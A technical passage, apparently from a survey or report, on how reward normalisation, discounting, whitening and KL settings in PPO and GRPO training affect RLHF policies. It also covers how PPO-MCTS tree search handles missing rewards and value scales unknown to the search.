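The factor exp(−μ0/(σ0β)) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the rescaling removes it.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses the same probability, their raw rewards differ by 1, and β = 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. With σ0 = 1, the best policy prefers the better response by e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. With σ0 = 2, the ratio is e^5 to 1, or about 148 to 1. Trained policies do not reach these ratios. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward at each KL divergence. Their policies were well short of it after 2 million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

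Two runs with the same β are therefore comparable only if their rewards have the same scale. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used KL coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, far above the usual RLHF values, because its reward was a negative mean squared error of large magnitude. The scale can also differ enough to matter between reward models of different sizes. If Huang and colleagues had divided the rewards from their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models by the spreads they measured, their β of 0.05 would have been equivalent to coefficients of 0.068 and 0.096 on the raw rewards. They did not divide, so the same 0.05 was a weaker constraint for the larger model, whose rewards were more spread out.

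The formula also suggests a side effect that none of these papers tested. Noisy labels produce rewards with a small spread, and dividing by σ0 enlarges it. A reward model trained on comparisons close to coin flips would then pull the policy away from the reference as hard as one trained on clear preferences, whereas the unnormalised reward would preserve the difference in confidence.

If a controller adjusts β until the KL divergence reaches a target, σ0 affects the final β instead of the best policy. The target determines the product σ0β, so doubling σ0 would halve the final β. This too follows from the formula and assumes that training gets close to the optimum.

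### When the shift does not cancel

The constant μ0 cancels only if it changes the total reward of every response by the same amount. This condition fails if the program discounts rewards, or if it normalises them and then assigns a fixed reward of −1 to responses without an end token.

When γ is below 1, discounting multiplies a terminal reward by γ^(T−1) in the return from the first token of a T-token response. The shift of −μ0/σ0 shrinks by the same factor, so it has less effect on longer responses. With γ = 0.99, μ0 = 3 and σ0 = 2, the shift adds about −0.92 to the return for a 50-token response and −0.34 for a 150-token response.

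| Raw reward | Reward used in training | Return at 50 tokens | Return at 150 tokens | Favoured length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 (raw) | 2.44 | 0.89 | Shorter |
| 4 | 0.5 (normalised) | 0.31 | 0.11 | Shorter |
| 2 | 2 (raw) | 1.22 | 0.45 | Shorter |
| 2 | −0.5 (normalised) | −0.31 | −0.11 | Longer |

Subtracting the mean reverses the length preference for the below-average response, because discounting makes a negative reward less bad the later it comes. A positive μ0 therefore shifts the preference toward longer texts, and a negative μ0 toward shorter ones.

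Published work on discounting mostly covers positive rewards. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For γ close to 1, they show that the expected return is approximately

success rate × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

where L is the average length of the correct answers. The best policy therefore puts accuracy first and breaks ties in favour of short correct answers. In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounting the correctness reward over the reasoning tokens shortened responses substantially and kept accuracy level with the undiscounted baseline.

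Subtracting 1 from every reward makes a correct answer earn 0 and a wrong one −1. By the same algebra, the expected return becomes approximately −(failure rate) × (1 − (1 − γ)(L_wrong − 1)), where L_wrong is the average length of wrong answers. Making wrong answers longer therefore raises the expected return, while the length of correct answers has no effect on it. With γ = 1, the original and shifted rewards would have the same best policies.

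*ProCredit* (2026), which trains agents that act over many turns, uses the term "length tax" for the way discounting penalises extra turns. Inserting a turn that changes nothing reduces the credit of earlier turns by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of the rewards still to come, or 5% of that value at γ = 0.95. In its experiments, trajectories were shorter at all three levels of task difficulty. If the discounted value is negative, inserting a turn increases the credit of earlier turns instead.

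These cases are uncommon in practice. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers usually set γ to 1 and have rarely explored other values.

Even with γ = 1, the shift can affect how training reaches the optimum. PPO usually estimates a token's advantage by summing the value model's one-step prediction errors from that token onward, weighting an error k steps ahead by λ^k. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, a prediction error at the last token barely affects the advantages of early tokens in a long response. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) show in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that the average loss over a T-token response is then roughly proportional to −R/(T(1 − λ)), where R is the terminal reward minus the value model's last prediction. PPO therefore favours longer responses when R is negative, because spreading it over more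 tokens lowers the loss, and shorter ones when R is positive. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5, and the loss fell as the responses grew longer.

Their theorem assumes that R has the same sign as the reward. A value model that has learned to expect −0.5 would make R close to zero, and the pressure would fade. The choice of μ0 should therefore matter most while the value model is still adjusting. That adjustment could take some time if the trainers copied the value model from a reward model that produces raw scores. With μ0 = 3, such a value model would predict about 3 near the end of an average response whose normalised reward is 0, so R would start at about −3. This is an inference from the theorem, and Fatemi and colleagues did not test it.

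### Standardising each prompt separately

GRPO computes a mean and a standard deviation for each prompt, so the effective KL coefficient differs from prompt to prompt. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which makes the effective coefficient β√(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5β for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 0.22β for one it solves 5% of the time, so hard prompts get a weaker KL penalty relative to their raw reward.

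Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, worked out what this does to the distance between the initial policy and the best one. With raw rewards, the leading term of the KL divergence between them is p(1 − p)/(2β²), so prompts of middling difficulty offer the most room for learning. After standardisation it is

KL(p_initial ‖ p*) = 1/(2β²) + O(β⁻³)

and the factor p(1 − p) is gone. The effective coefficient leads to the same result: putting β√(p(1 − p)) in place of β in the raw formula cancels p(1 − p).

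This expansion is accurate only for a strong KL penalty. With β = 10, the leading term is 0.0050, and the exact divergence is 0.0050 for p = 0.5 and 0.0058 for p = 0.05. With β = 0.05, a realistic value for RLHF, the leading term is 200, but the exact divergence is about 19 for p = 0.5 and 84 for p = 0.05. At this β, standardisation makes the best policy move much further on the hard prompt, instead of equally far on both. The GRPO runs in the paper used no KL penalty, so they do not test the formula.

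The updates still depend on difficulty, through the factor √(p(1 − p)) that Bay and Yearick also found. Liu, Cao and colleagues used this factor to weight prompts in a different training method, in which a model learns from its own predictions after seeing feedback. On Qwen3-8B, the weighting raised average accuracy by 3.2 points and did better than weighting by p(1 − p). The experiment supports the weighting but provides little evidence about the KL formula.

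### Raw rewards and normalised values in one search

A value model trained on normalised rewards predicts normalised returns. Suppose γ = 1, the KL penalties are small enough to ignore, and the normalisation constants are μ0 = 3 and σ0 = 2. A search has found a finished answer, with a raw score of 4 from the reward model, and an unfinished branch, with V = 0.8 from the value model.

The finished answer's normalised reward is (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5, which is below the branch's 0.8, so the search should continue. In raw units, the branch has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 + 3 = 4.6, compared with 4 for the finished answer. If the search compares the raw 4 with the normalised 0.8, it picks the finished answer and stops too early.

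A negative mean can cause the opposite mistake. With μ0 = −3 and σ0 = 2, a finished answer with a raw reward of −2 has a normalised reward of 0.5. If the unfinished branch has V = 0.2, the search should stop. If the search compares the raw reward with V instead, it continues and may discard a good answer.

The problem remains even when the reward is centred. With μ0 = 0 and σ0 = 2, an answer with a raw reward of 1.2 beats a branch with V = 0.8, although the answer's normalised reward is only 0.6. When σ0 is above 1, raw scores make above-average answers look better, and below-average answers look worse, than normalised scores do.

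This mistake doesn't affect best-of-n if it ranks finished responses by the reward model alone, because normalisation preserves their order. It can change the result if the ranking includes a KL penalty. For example, two finished responses might have raw rewards of 5 and 4, and summed log probability ratios (policy over reference) of 7 and 2. With β = 0.15, the penalties are 1.05 and 0.30, so the first response wins by 3.95 to 3.70 on the raw scale. Normalising with σ0 = 2 shrinks its reward advantage from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the extra penalty of 0.75, so the second response wins. The cause is again the change in the effective KL coefficient, which here affects the outcome of a search rather than of training.

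### Four training choices and what they force on a search

Liu and colleagues, who combined PPO value models with tree search, list four common choices in PPO code that can leave a search without a number it needs. They propose using the terminal value in place of the terminal reward, and the average value of the state a step leads to in place of the step's Q-value. The second substitution ignores the KL penalty for the step.

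| Training choice | What the search may lack | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed normalisation | μ0 and σ0 | Terminal value for terminal reward |
| Reward whitening | Mean and standard deviation of each minibatch | Average value of the next state for Q-value |
| KL terms clamped at zero | Whether the trainers clamped them | Average value of the next state for Q-value |
| Adaptive β | The final β | Average value of the next state for Q-value |

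Liu and colleagues warn that dropping the KL penalty increases the risk that the search exploits errors in the learned score. To avoid this in their sentiment and toxicity experiments, they trained new PPO models with whitening and adaptive β turned off, which let them compute the penalties exactly with β = 0.15. Their chatbot had both turned on, so they had to use the second substitution.

**Fixed normalisation** affects only the terminal reward, so a search that lacks μ0 and σ0 can still compute the KL penalties in the right units. Using the terminal value removes the need for the constants only if the value model's output on a complete text is in normalised units. PPO does not train that output directly, so a value model copied from a reward model may keep some of the raw scale in it. Training on states one token from the end probably changes that output too, since the same weights produce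 the values for both, but Liu and colleagues do not report checking this.

**Whitening** causes more trouble than a missing scale factor. Liu and colleagues describe it as scaling each batch's step rewards by an unknown number. But the code that Huang and colleagues print also adds the minibatch mean m back (the option is, confusingly, `shift_mean=False`), which puts the constant m(1 − 1/s) on every step. With γ = 1, the return from step t becomes

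G′_t = G_t/s + (T − t + 1) m(1 − 1/s)

The second term grows with the number of tokens still to come. In the earlier example of 50-token summaries, the standard deviation s was 0.63 and the offset was −0.053 per token. Two branches with the same raw return, one with 10 tokens left and the other with 40, would differ by 1.6 in whitened value, equivalent to one point of raw reward. To correct this, the search would need m and the branch's remaining length as well as s, and it can only estimate the remaining length.

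The offset can also change sign. If every terminal reward in this batch were 9 instead of 4.5, m and s would both double and the offset would become +0.037 per token, a bonus for length. The whitened reward at the last token would rise only from 7.09 to 7.18. When all the responses in a batch have the same length T and the same positive terminal reward, the whitened reward at the last token is always close to √T, regardless of the terminal reward's size. A value model trained this way can therefore produce large predictions that depend more on length than on quality. These calculations follow from the code and describe an idealised batch. In a real batch, differences between the responses' rewards would remain after dividing by s.

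For whitening, the table gives only the substitution that Liu and colleagues name. Whitening also puts the terminal reward on an unknown scale, because the terminal reward is part of the last step's reward. A search with a whitened value model and a raw reward model should therefore also replace the terminal reward with the terminal value.

Clamping replaces the logarithm of p/p_ref with zero when it is negative, so there is no bonus for a token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference. The clamped penalty no longer averages to the KL divergence. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference policy gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.020, but the average clamped term is 0.109, more than five times as large. Clamping also penalises length, since no token can reduce the total penalty. A search without the clamp would include bonuses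 that were absent from the value model's training.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses a related practice, in which the program limits the log-ratio of a whole response to between −τ and τ. A small τ makes the estimated penalty less noisy, but it also changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data does not remove. The same reasoning applies to a clamp at zero, which affects ordinary tokens as well as extreme ones. If the trainers' code is public, the problem is easy to fix by applying the same clamp during the search.

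**Adaptive β** can end far from its starting value. The controller of Ziegler and colleagues updates it after each batch:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β (1 + 0.1e)

Each update changes β by at most 2%, but 35 increases of that size double it, and a run of 2 million responses in batches of 1,024 has nearly 2,000 updates. The final β can therefore be found in a training log but not in the configuration file, which usually records the starting value and the target. The value model learned from returns computed with slightly earlier values of β, but the mismatch should be minor because the steps are so small.

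### Recovering lost constants

Anyone with the reward model, the training prompts and the initial policy can re-estimate μ0 and σ0 by sampling and scoring new responses. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a normalised reward z is about √((1 + z²/2)/n), where n is the number of responses, each to a different prompt. For z = 0.5, that is 0.11 with 100 responses and 0.03 with 1,000. The gap in the first search example was 0.3, so 1,000 responses would be more than enough to resolve it. Sampling ten responses to each of 100 prompts would be less accurate than sampling one response to each of 1,000, because the rewards of responses to the same prompt tend to be correlated.

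The sampling has to match the original setup. Ziegler and colleagues built a sampling temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 into their initial policy, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would give different texts and probably a different mean. Length limits and cut-off rules matter for the same reason.

If the initial policy is missing, the reference policy can often replace it, since trainers usually use the same frozen model for both. The final policy is not a suitable replacement because training raised its rewards, so using its mean as μ0 would score every finished answer too low relative to an unfinished branch.

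Two indirect methods of estimating μ0 and σ0 follow from the formulas above, though none of the cited papers tests them. The first, which needs both the value model and the reward model, is to generate many responses, record the value model's prediction just before the end token, and fit a line to these predictions as a function of the raw rewards. The slope estimates 1/σ0 and the intercept estimates −μ0/σ0. If the value model's predictions stay too close to their average, the slope would be too shallow and the estimate of σ0 too large.

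The second method uses the policy, the reference policy and the reward model. For two responses to the same prompt, the formula for the best policy gives

log( p(y_1|x) / p_ref(y_1|x) ) − log( p(y_2|x) / p_ref(y_2|x) ) = (r_1 − r_2) / (σ0β)

Many such pairs would give an estimate of σ0β, and dividing by a known β would then give σ0. But if the policy stopped short of the optimum, it has moved too little and the estimate will be too high. The mean μ0 cancels from the formula, so data about the policy can't recover it this way.

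Whitening statistics are harder to reconstruct because every minibatch had its own. Someone with the final policy, reference policy, reward model, prompts and final β could generate new batches and compute typical values of m and s for the end of training. This would give an average correction, not the scale of any particular target, and it would not remove the offset that depends on remaining length.

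If the reward model was never released, or the reward depends on an unknown answer, none of these methods works and there is no raw reward to convert. A developer might still have μ0 and σ0 from the training questions, but cannot calculate (r − μ0)/σ0 for a new question without r.

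## How does tree search run when a value model replaces the reward?

When no reward is available, a tree search has no score for either unfinished or finished branches. Most designs need a learned value only for the unfinished ones. In Go, for example, a value network estimates who is ahead mid-game, and the rules decide who won at the end. Leblond and colleagues say that MCTS customarily uses the true score at terminal nodes, where the text is complete, but their translation search used the value network there too.

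### Translation on values alone

Leblond and colleagues wanted translations with high BLEU scores, but computing BLEU requires a human reference translation. They first trained an ordinary translation model, used it to translate every source sentence in the training data, and scored each result against the human translation. They then trained a network to predict a full machine translation's score from the source sentence and part of that translation. The loss covered every position up to the end, so the network also trained on complete translations, with their actual scores as targets.

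To choose each token, the program runs a fixed number of simulations, 50 in the main experiments. A simulation starts at the root, which holds the translation so far, and moves from child to child by the PUCT rule until it reaches a node that it has not opened before. The network then computes next-token probabilities and a value v for that node. If the node holds a complete translation, the program still uses v. Finally, it updates the mean value V̄ and the visit count N of every node on the path back to the root:

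V̄(s) ← ( N(s) V̄(s) + v ) / ( N(s) + 1 ),  N(s) ← N(s) + 1

This setup has no per-token rewards and no discounting, so v reaches every ancestor unchanged. After the last simulation, the search outputs the token whose node it visited most. Leblond and colleagues also tried backing up the maximum value instead of the mean, and choosing the child with the highest value instead of the one with the most visits. For BLEU, they kept means and visit counts.

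They used values alone even for Multilingual BERTScore, which needs no reference because it compares a translation with its source sentence. They could therefore also test rollouts for this metric, in which the program completes the translation greedily from each new node and backs up the actual score. Rollouts require a computable score, and each simulation has to generate the rest of the translation.

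### The PPO-MCTS algorithm

Liu and colleagues' method, PPO-MCTS, applies the same kind of search to a policy and value model trained with PPO. The bookkeeping is more complicated because PPO's returns include a KL penalty for every token. Each node s has a visit count N(s) and a mean value V̄(s). Each edge represents taking action a in state s and has a Q-value Q(s, a). The program first expands and evaluates the root, then runs S simulations of four stages each.

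**Select.** Starting from the root, the program repeatedly moves to the child with the highest PUCT score:

a* = argmax_a [ Q(s, a) + c_puct · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)) ]

Here s′ is the state after action a, and p(a|s) is the policy's probability for that action. The first term favours tokens with a high estimated return. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for tokens to which the policy assigns high probability and that the search has rarely visited. Each visit to a token shrinks its bonus, and visits to its siblings slowly raise it.

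When the program reaches an unexplored node, it **expands** the node by adding a child for each of the k most probable next tokens. The search can't choose any other token at that node, even if it would lead to better text. A temperature τ_e above 1 flattens the policy's probabilities, which gives the less likely of these k tokens a larger exploration bonus.

**Evaluate.** The value model reads the text at the new node s* and returns V(s*), which becomes the node's initial mean value, with a visit count of 1. If the text is complete, the terminal reward replaces V(s*). The program also initializes the Q-value of every outgoing edge to V(s*), whereas standard MCTS would start at zero. Liu and colleagues use no rollouts, like Leblond and colleagues in their main method.

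**Back up.** Moving from the new node to the root, the program updates each parent s of a node s′ on the path:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ V̄(s′)

V̄(s) ← Σ_a N(s′) Q(s, a) / Σ_a N(s′)

N(s) ← N(s) + 1

The step reward r(s, a) is the KL penalty for the token a. After S simulations, the program chooses the next token with probabilities that depend on the visit counts of the root's children:

p(a | s_t) ∝ N(s_t, a)^(1/τ_d)

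As the temperature τ_d approaches 0, the program always picks the most visited child. With τ_d = 2, a child with four times as many visits as another is only twice as likely to be picked. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and starts again from there.

Terminal nodes need special handling. PPO's step reward already includes the terminal reward r at the last token, and the evaluate stage also gives r to the terminal node, so the program has to leave r out of one of them to avoid counting it twice in the backup. It also must not expand a terminal node, because the value model's output on text after an end token has no defined meaning. If the search selects the same terminal node again, it goes straight to the backup. The printed pseudocode raises only the visit counts of the node's ancestors, so an implementation also has to raise the terminal node's own count. Otherwise that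 count would stay at one no matter how often the search returned to the node.

Each simulation needs one call to the policy and one to the value model. If the two networks are the same size, running S simulations per token makes decoding roughly 2S times slower than plain sampling. With S = 50, a 20-token continuation takes about 1,000 calls to each network, compared with 20 policy calls for sampling. The program can save some of this work by keeping the part of the tree below the chosen token. If S simulations are spread over k children, the most visited child has at least S/k of them, and usually many more.

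### Three simulations by hand

Suppose the policy is writing a positive hotel review and has reached "The room was clean". The search considers two next tokens, "and" and the end token. Their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 under the policy, and both are 0.3 under the reference policy. With β = 0.15, the penalty is 0.15 × log 2 = 0.104 for "and" and zero for the end token. Let c_puct = 1 and γ = 1, and let the value model's estimate for the root be 0.5. Both edges start with a Q-value of 0.5.

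| Simulation | PUCT score of "and" | PUCT score of end token | Text evaluated | Its value | Q("and") afterwards | Q(end) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 0.800 | "… clean and" | 0.4 | 0.296 | 0.5 (initial) |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.924 | "… clean", finished | 0.5 (terminal reward) | 0.296 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.760 | "… clean and quiet" | 0.9 | 0.796 | 0.5 |

In the first simulation, the search selects "and" because it has the higher probability. The value model gives the longer text 0.4, and subtracting the penalty leaves a Q-value of 0.296. The root's visit count rises from 1 to 2, so in the second simulation the bonus is 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.424 for "and" and 0.3 × √2 = 0.424 for the end token. The search selects the end token because it has the higher Q-value. Its text is complete, so it receives the terminal reward, which is 0.5 in this example.

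In the third simulation, the bonuses are 0.520 for "and" and 0.260 for the end token. The program moves to "and", which it has already expanded, and selects "quiet" below it. If "quiet" has no KL penalty and a value of 0.9, the mean value of "and" becomes 0.9, and its Q-value becomes 0.9 − 0.104 = 0.796. The root's mean value is then (2 × 0.796 + 1 × 0.5)/3 = 0.697. The search has visited "and" twice and the end token once, so greedy decoding chooses "and". With τ_d = 2, "and" would have a probability of 59%.

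The mean for "and" no longer includes its first evaluation, 0.4. Liu and colleagues describe V̄ as the mean over a node's subtree, including the node itself, but their update formula averages only over the node's visited children. The formula of Leblond and colleagues would include the first evaluation and give (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65. A single overestimated child therefore has more influence in PPO-MCTS, at least until the search has visited its siblings.

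### Replacing the terminal reward with the terminal value

If r can't be computed in the second simulation, Liu and colleagues instead use the terminal value V(s_{T+1}), where s_{T+1} is the complete text including its last token. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, and the KL penalty still applies to every token, including the last.

When a value model replaces the reward, the search no longer has the actual score of each finished text. How much this matters depends on what the reward is computed from. A sentiment classifier reads only the text, so a perfect value model could reproduce its score. BLEU also depends on a reference translation. Two finished translations may look equally good to any network that reads only the source and the output, even though one happens to match the reference's wording and gets a much higher score. The best such a value model can do is give both the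 average score of such translations.

An error in the terminal value also affects where the text stops. Suppose the value model gives the finished review 0.9 instead of its true reward of 0.5. In the third simulation, the end token's PUCT score is then 0.9 + 0.260 = 1.160, compared with 0.816 for "and". The search returns to the end token and never reaches "quiet", so greedy decoding ends the review after "clean". A value that is too low would make the search avoid the end token.

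A search that gives each node as many children as it runs simulations builds a shallow tree, so early in a text it reaches few finished texts, although the end token can be among the k candidates at any step. Deeper trees reach more finished texts. Wan, Feng and colleagues (2024) report in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* that their search with a learned value function can handle trees 64 levels deep.

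### Replacing the Q-value with the child's mean value

If the reference policy or the size of the penalty is unknown, the program can't compute r(s, a), so Liu and colleagues use

Q(s, a) ≈ V̄(s′)

This discards the discount factor and the KL penalty for the step. With β = 0.15, a token that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy incurs a penalty of 0.345, and the penalties add up along a branch. In the example, leaving out the penalty of 0.104 would raise the final Q-value of "and" from 0.796 to 0.9. This would not change any of the three choices, but it would change the third if the finished review had a reward of 0.63. The third simulation would then select the end token, by 0.890 to 0.816, if the penalty were included, and "and", by 0.920 to 0.890, if it were left out.

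Search omits the KL penalties for tokens inside the tree, which causes the partial loss of KL regularisation that Liu and colleagues warn about. The value model learned from returns that included penalties, so V(s′) still contains the expected penalties for tokens after s′. The omission biases the search toward longer branches. If the average penalty is 0.05 per token, a node four tokens deep has about 0.2 less in penalties ahead of it than the root does, so its value is about 0.2 higher even if the text has not improved.

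The policy's probabilities also restrain the search, since they determine the k candidates and the size of each exploration bonus. This keeps the output near the trained policy, but that policy may already be far from the reference policy.

With both substitutions, the search uses no reward. It averages the value model's outputs and passes them up the tree, much as Leblond and colleagues did. The plugin that Liu and colleagues released uses only a policy and a value model, with no reward model or reference policy.

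### What each of the four tasks used

Liu and colleagues tested PPO-MCTS on four tasks. In each one, the number of candidates k equalled the number of simulations per token.

| Task | Simulations per token | Terminal value for terminal reward? | Child's mean value for Q? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sentiment | 50 | Yes | No, β = 0.15 | The reward was the final objective |
| Reducing toxicity | 20 | Yes | No, β = 0.15 | The reward was the final objective |
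| Writing background knowledge for a question | 10 | Yes | No, β = 0.2 | The reward required the true answer |
| Helpful and harmless chatbot | 20 | Not stated | Yes | Training used whitening and an adaptive β |

Liu and colleagues do not say what score the chatbot's search gave to finished replies. A raw reward would not have matched the value model's whitened scale.

### Is the terminal value a fair substitute?

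PPO trains the value model on the states s_1 to s_T, each of which has a next token and a return that starts with that token's reward. The complete text s_{T+1} has no next token and so no such return. *On Monte Carlo Tree Search and Reinforcement Learning* defines a terminal state as one with no available actions, so no rewards follow it and its return is zero. Under PPO's definition, the correct value of every complete text is therefore 0, whether the text is good or bad, because the reward belongs to the step that finished it. A value model that had learned this would be useless for comparing complete texts. The substitution can work only because PPO leaves the model's output for complete texts untrained, and it relies on that output being close to r anyway.

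Leblond and colleagues did not have this problem because they trained their value network to predict the final score from any position, including the last.

Liu and colleagues offer the defence that many implementations initialize the value model from the reward model. This defence has a sound basis, because an exact copy of the reward model outputs exactly r on a complete text. But PPO then changes the same weights to fit other positions, so it is less clear what happens to the output on a complete text.

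The required changes can be large. Huang and colleagues note that a value model copied from a reward model starts with the same mostly negative outputs before the end token. In their example, PPO would have to raise those outputs by several points to predict a return near the end token's 0.65. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the value model's output layer as a weighted sum of the network's internal features plus a constant b. If PPO did this only by raising b by 5, the terminal value would rise from 0.65 to 5.65. In practice, training can also change the other weights, so the terminal value might move much less, but the loss does not determine how far it moves.

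A constant error of this kind would make stopping look better than continuing at every step, even though it would not change the ranking of finished texts. The search has to compare stopping with continuing as well as compare finished texts, so ranking finished texts well isn't enough.

The defence is weaker still if PPO used normalised rewards. Take the earlier constants, μ0 = 3 and σ0 = 2, and a finished answer with a raw reward of 4. The copied value model initially outputs 4 for this text, but the search needs the normalised reward, (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. If the output stays at 4, the substitution just reproduces the raw reward, and the mismatch of scales remains. If training moves it to 0.5, the substitution works, but only because training on earlier positions happened to carry over to the final one. The initialisation could still help with ranking, since the model may continue to score good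 texts above bad ones as its scale changes. But it gives no reason to expect the right scale, which the substitution was supposed to provide when μ0 and σ0 are lost.

It is also unclear how often the value model starts from the reward model. Lambert traces this practice to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and says that others start from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning and add a new, random output layer. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) started its value model from the reward model but lists implementations that used the supervised model or the base model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the policy and value function are often two output layers on one shared network. When the value model did not start from the reward model, its terminal value never equalled r.

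In two of the three tasks where Liu and colleagues report using the terminal value, the value model almost certainly did not start from the reward model. The sentiment reward came from a classifier built on DistilBERT, a different kind of network from the GPT-2 policy, and the toxicity reward came from Perspective API, an online service whose weights they could not have copied. The chatbot's value model did start from its reward model, but they don't mention using the terminal value for that task. Their best-of-n baseline, which used the value model to choose among finished samples, is another reason for caution. On sentiment, choosing from 50 samples this way did no better than taking one.

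The value one token earlier, V(s_T), is a poor substitute even though PPO did train it, because it averages over everything the policy might do next, not only stopping. Suppose the policy stops with probability 0.2 and earns 1 if it does, and would earn 3 on average if it continued. Ignoring KL penalties, V(s_T) is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6, so using it would give a finished text worth 1 a value of 2.6. In PPO-MCTS, the end token already has V(s_T) as its Q-value before its first visit, so visiting the finished text would give the search no new information about whether to stop.

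In principle, the search could recover the value of stopping from trained outputs by subtracting the other tokens' contribution:

Q(s_T, end) = [ V(s_T) − Σ_{a ≠ end} p(a|s_T) Q(s_T, a) ] / p(end|s_T)

In the example, this gives (2.6 − 2.4)/0.2 = 1, the correct value. But the formula requires Q-values for all the likely continuations, and dividing by 0.2 turns an error of 0.1 in V(s_T) into an error of 0.5. It is accurate only when the policy is nearly certain to stop, and then V(s_T) alone is almost as good.

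Those cases allow a check that Liu and colleagues don't report. A user can collect finished samples in which the policy gave the end token a probability above 0.99 and compare V(s_{T+1}) with V(s_T). The two should nearly agree if the KL penalty for the end token is small. A consistent gap would be an estimate of the terminal value's offset, which the user could subtract without access to the reward.

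Developers who still have the reward during training can avoid the problem. *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (2024) uses a value function to estimate expected reward and a separate outcome reward model to score whole trajectories. A PPO trainer could also add one squared-error term per response, with the complete text as input and the normalised terminal reward as target. The advantage calculation would have to treat the return after the end token as zero, or PPO would count the reward twice.

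## How can a search use values whose scale is unknown?

A search that uses the terminal value needs neither μ0 nor σ0, but the unknown scale is still a problem when the search adds values to numbers in other units. PUCT does this at every step by adding the exploration bonus, weighted by c_puct, to a branch's Q-value.

### A fixed bonus and values of any size

Liu and colleagues report that Q-values from PPO models can be in the tens, and they set c_puct to 8. In standard MCTS, a child has a Q-value of 0 until the search visits it. Suppose the first child that the search visits has a Q-value of 20. After 50 visits to the parent, an unvisited sibling with a probability of 0.1 has a bonus of

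8 × 0.1 × √50 / (1 + 0) ≈ 5.7

Its PUCT score is therefore 5.7, against more than 20 for the first child, and the search never visits it. A sibling would need a probability above 0.35 to get one visit in 50 simulations. In most positions every simulation goes through the policy's most probable token, so the search produces the same text as greedy decoding but uses about a hundred times as much compute.

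Values around −20 cause the opposite problem, because unvisited children are valued at 0, which looks better than any visited child's value. With 50 children and 50 simulations, the search visits each child once, so the visit counts contain no information about which token is best. The exception is when the policy gives one child a probability above about 0.7.

Part of the problem is the unit of the values. For any m > 0,

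argmax_a [ m Q(s, a) + c_puct U(s, a) ] = argmax_a [ Q(s, a) + (c_puct / m) U(s, a) ]

where U is the rest of the bonus, because dividing every score by m does not change which one is highest. Multiplying the values by m is therefore equivalent to dividing c_puct by m. If the trainers divided rewards by σ0 = 2, a search with c_puct = 8 behaves like a search on raw values with c_puct = 16. Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025), in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, use the same identity for UCT, an older selection rule whose bonus ignores the policy's probabilities. The identity requires everything inside Q to change by the same factor. If Q includes KL penalties, they have to be in the value model's units too.

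When c_puct is far too small for the scale of the values, PUCT almost always picks the action with the highest Q-value. When it is far too large, the values stop mattering and the search just reproduces the policy, with visit counts settling in proportion to the policy's probabilities.

The zero point is the other part of the problem. Adding the same constant to every child's Q-value would not affect which child the search selects. But the standard algorithm leaves unvisited children at 0, so an offset in the value model shifts only the visited ones. No choice of c_puct corrects this. In Go, values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so 0 is a sensible guess for an untried move. If a value model has an arbitrary offset, 0 could be far above or far below the value of anything the policy writes.

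Knowing the scale of the values would not be enough to set the exploration constant. Wan and colleagues trained their value functions on rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one in three reasoning tasks. They tried 0.3 and 3 for the constant's main term, and chose 3 for two of the tasks and 0.3 for the third. For chess endgames, they set the whole constant to 0. Tuning like this requires some way to judge the outputs, which a user without the reward may not have.

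### Starting each child at its parent's value

Liu and colleagues corrected the zero point by starting each new child's Q-value at the value model's output for its parent. In the example above, if the parent's value is 20 and the first child has a Q-value of 20.5 and a probability of 0.5, a sibling with a probability of 0.1 starts at 20 and gets its first visit in the seventh simulation. If the sibling started at 0, its first visit would take about 670 simulations.

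They tested the change on steering text towards positive sentiment, with 50 simulations per token. Success is the share of continuations with the desired sentiment. Diversity is the share of two-word or three-word sequences that are distinct across 25 samples per prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under GPT-2 XL, so lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Starting Q-value | c_puct | Success | Diversity (two words) | Diversity (three words) | Perplexity |
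|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's value | 8 | 86.72% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 3.42 |
| 0 | 8 | 78.75% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 2.47 |
| 0 | 16 | 79.66% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 2.79 |
| 0 | 32 | 73.97% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 3.14 |

Raising c_puct from 8 to 32 restored the diversity but lowered success by almost five points. This fits the distinction between unit and zero point. The bonus has to be as large as the values to lift an unvisited child from 0 to the level of its visited siblings. A bonus that large outweighs the much smaller differences between the siblings, which the search is supposed to act on.

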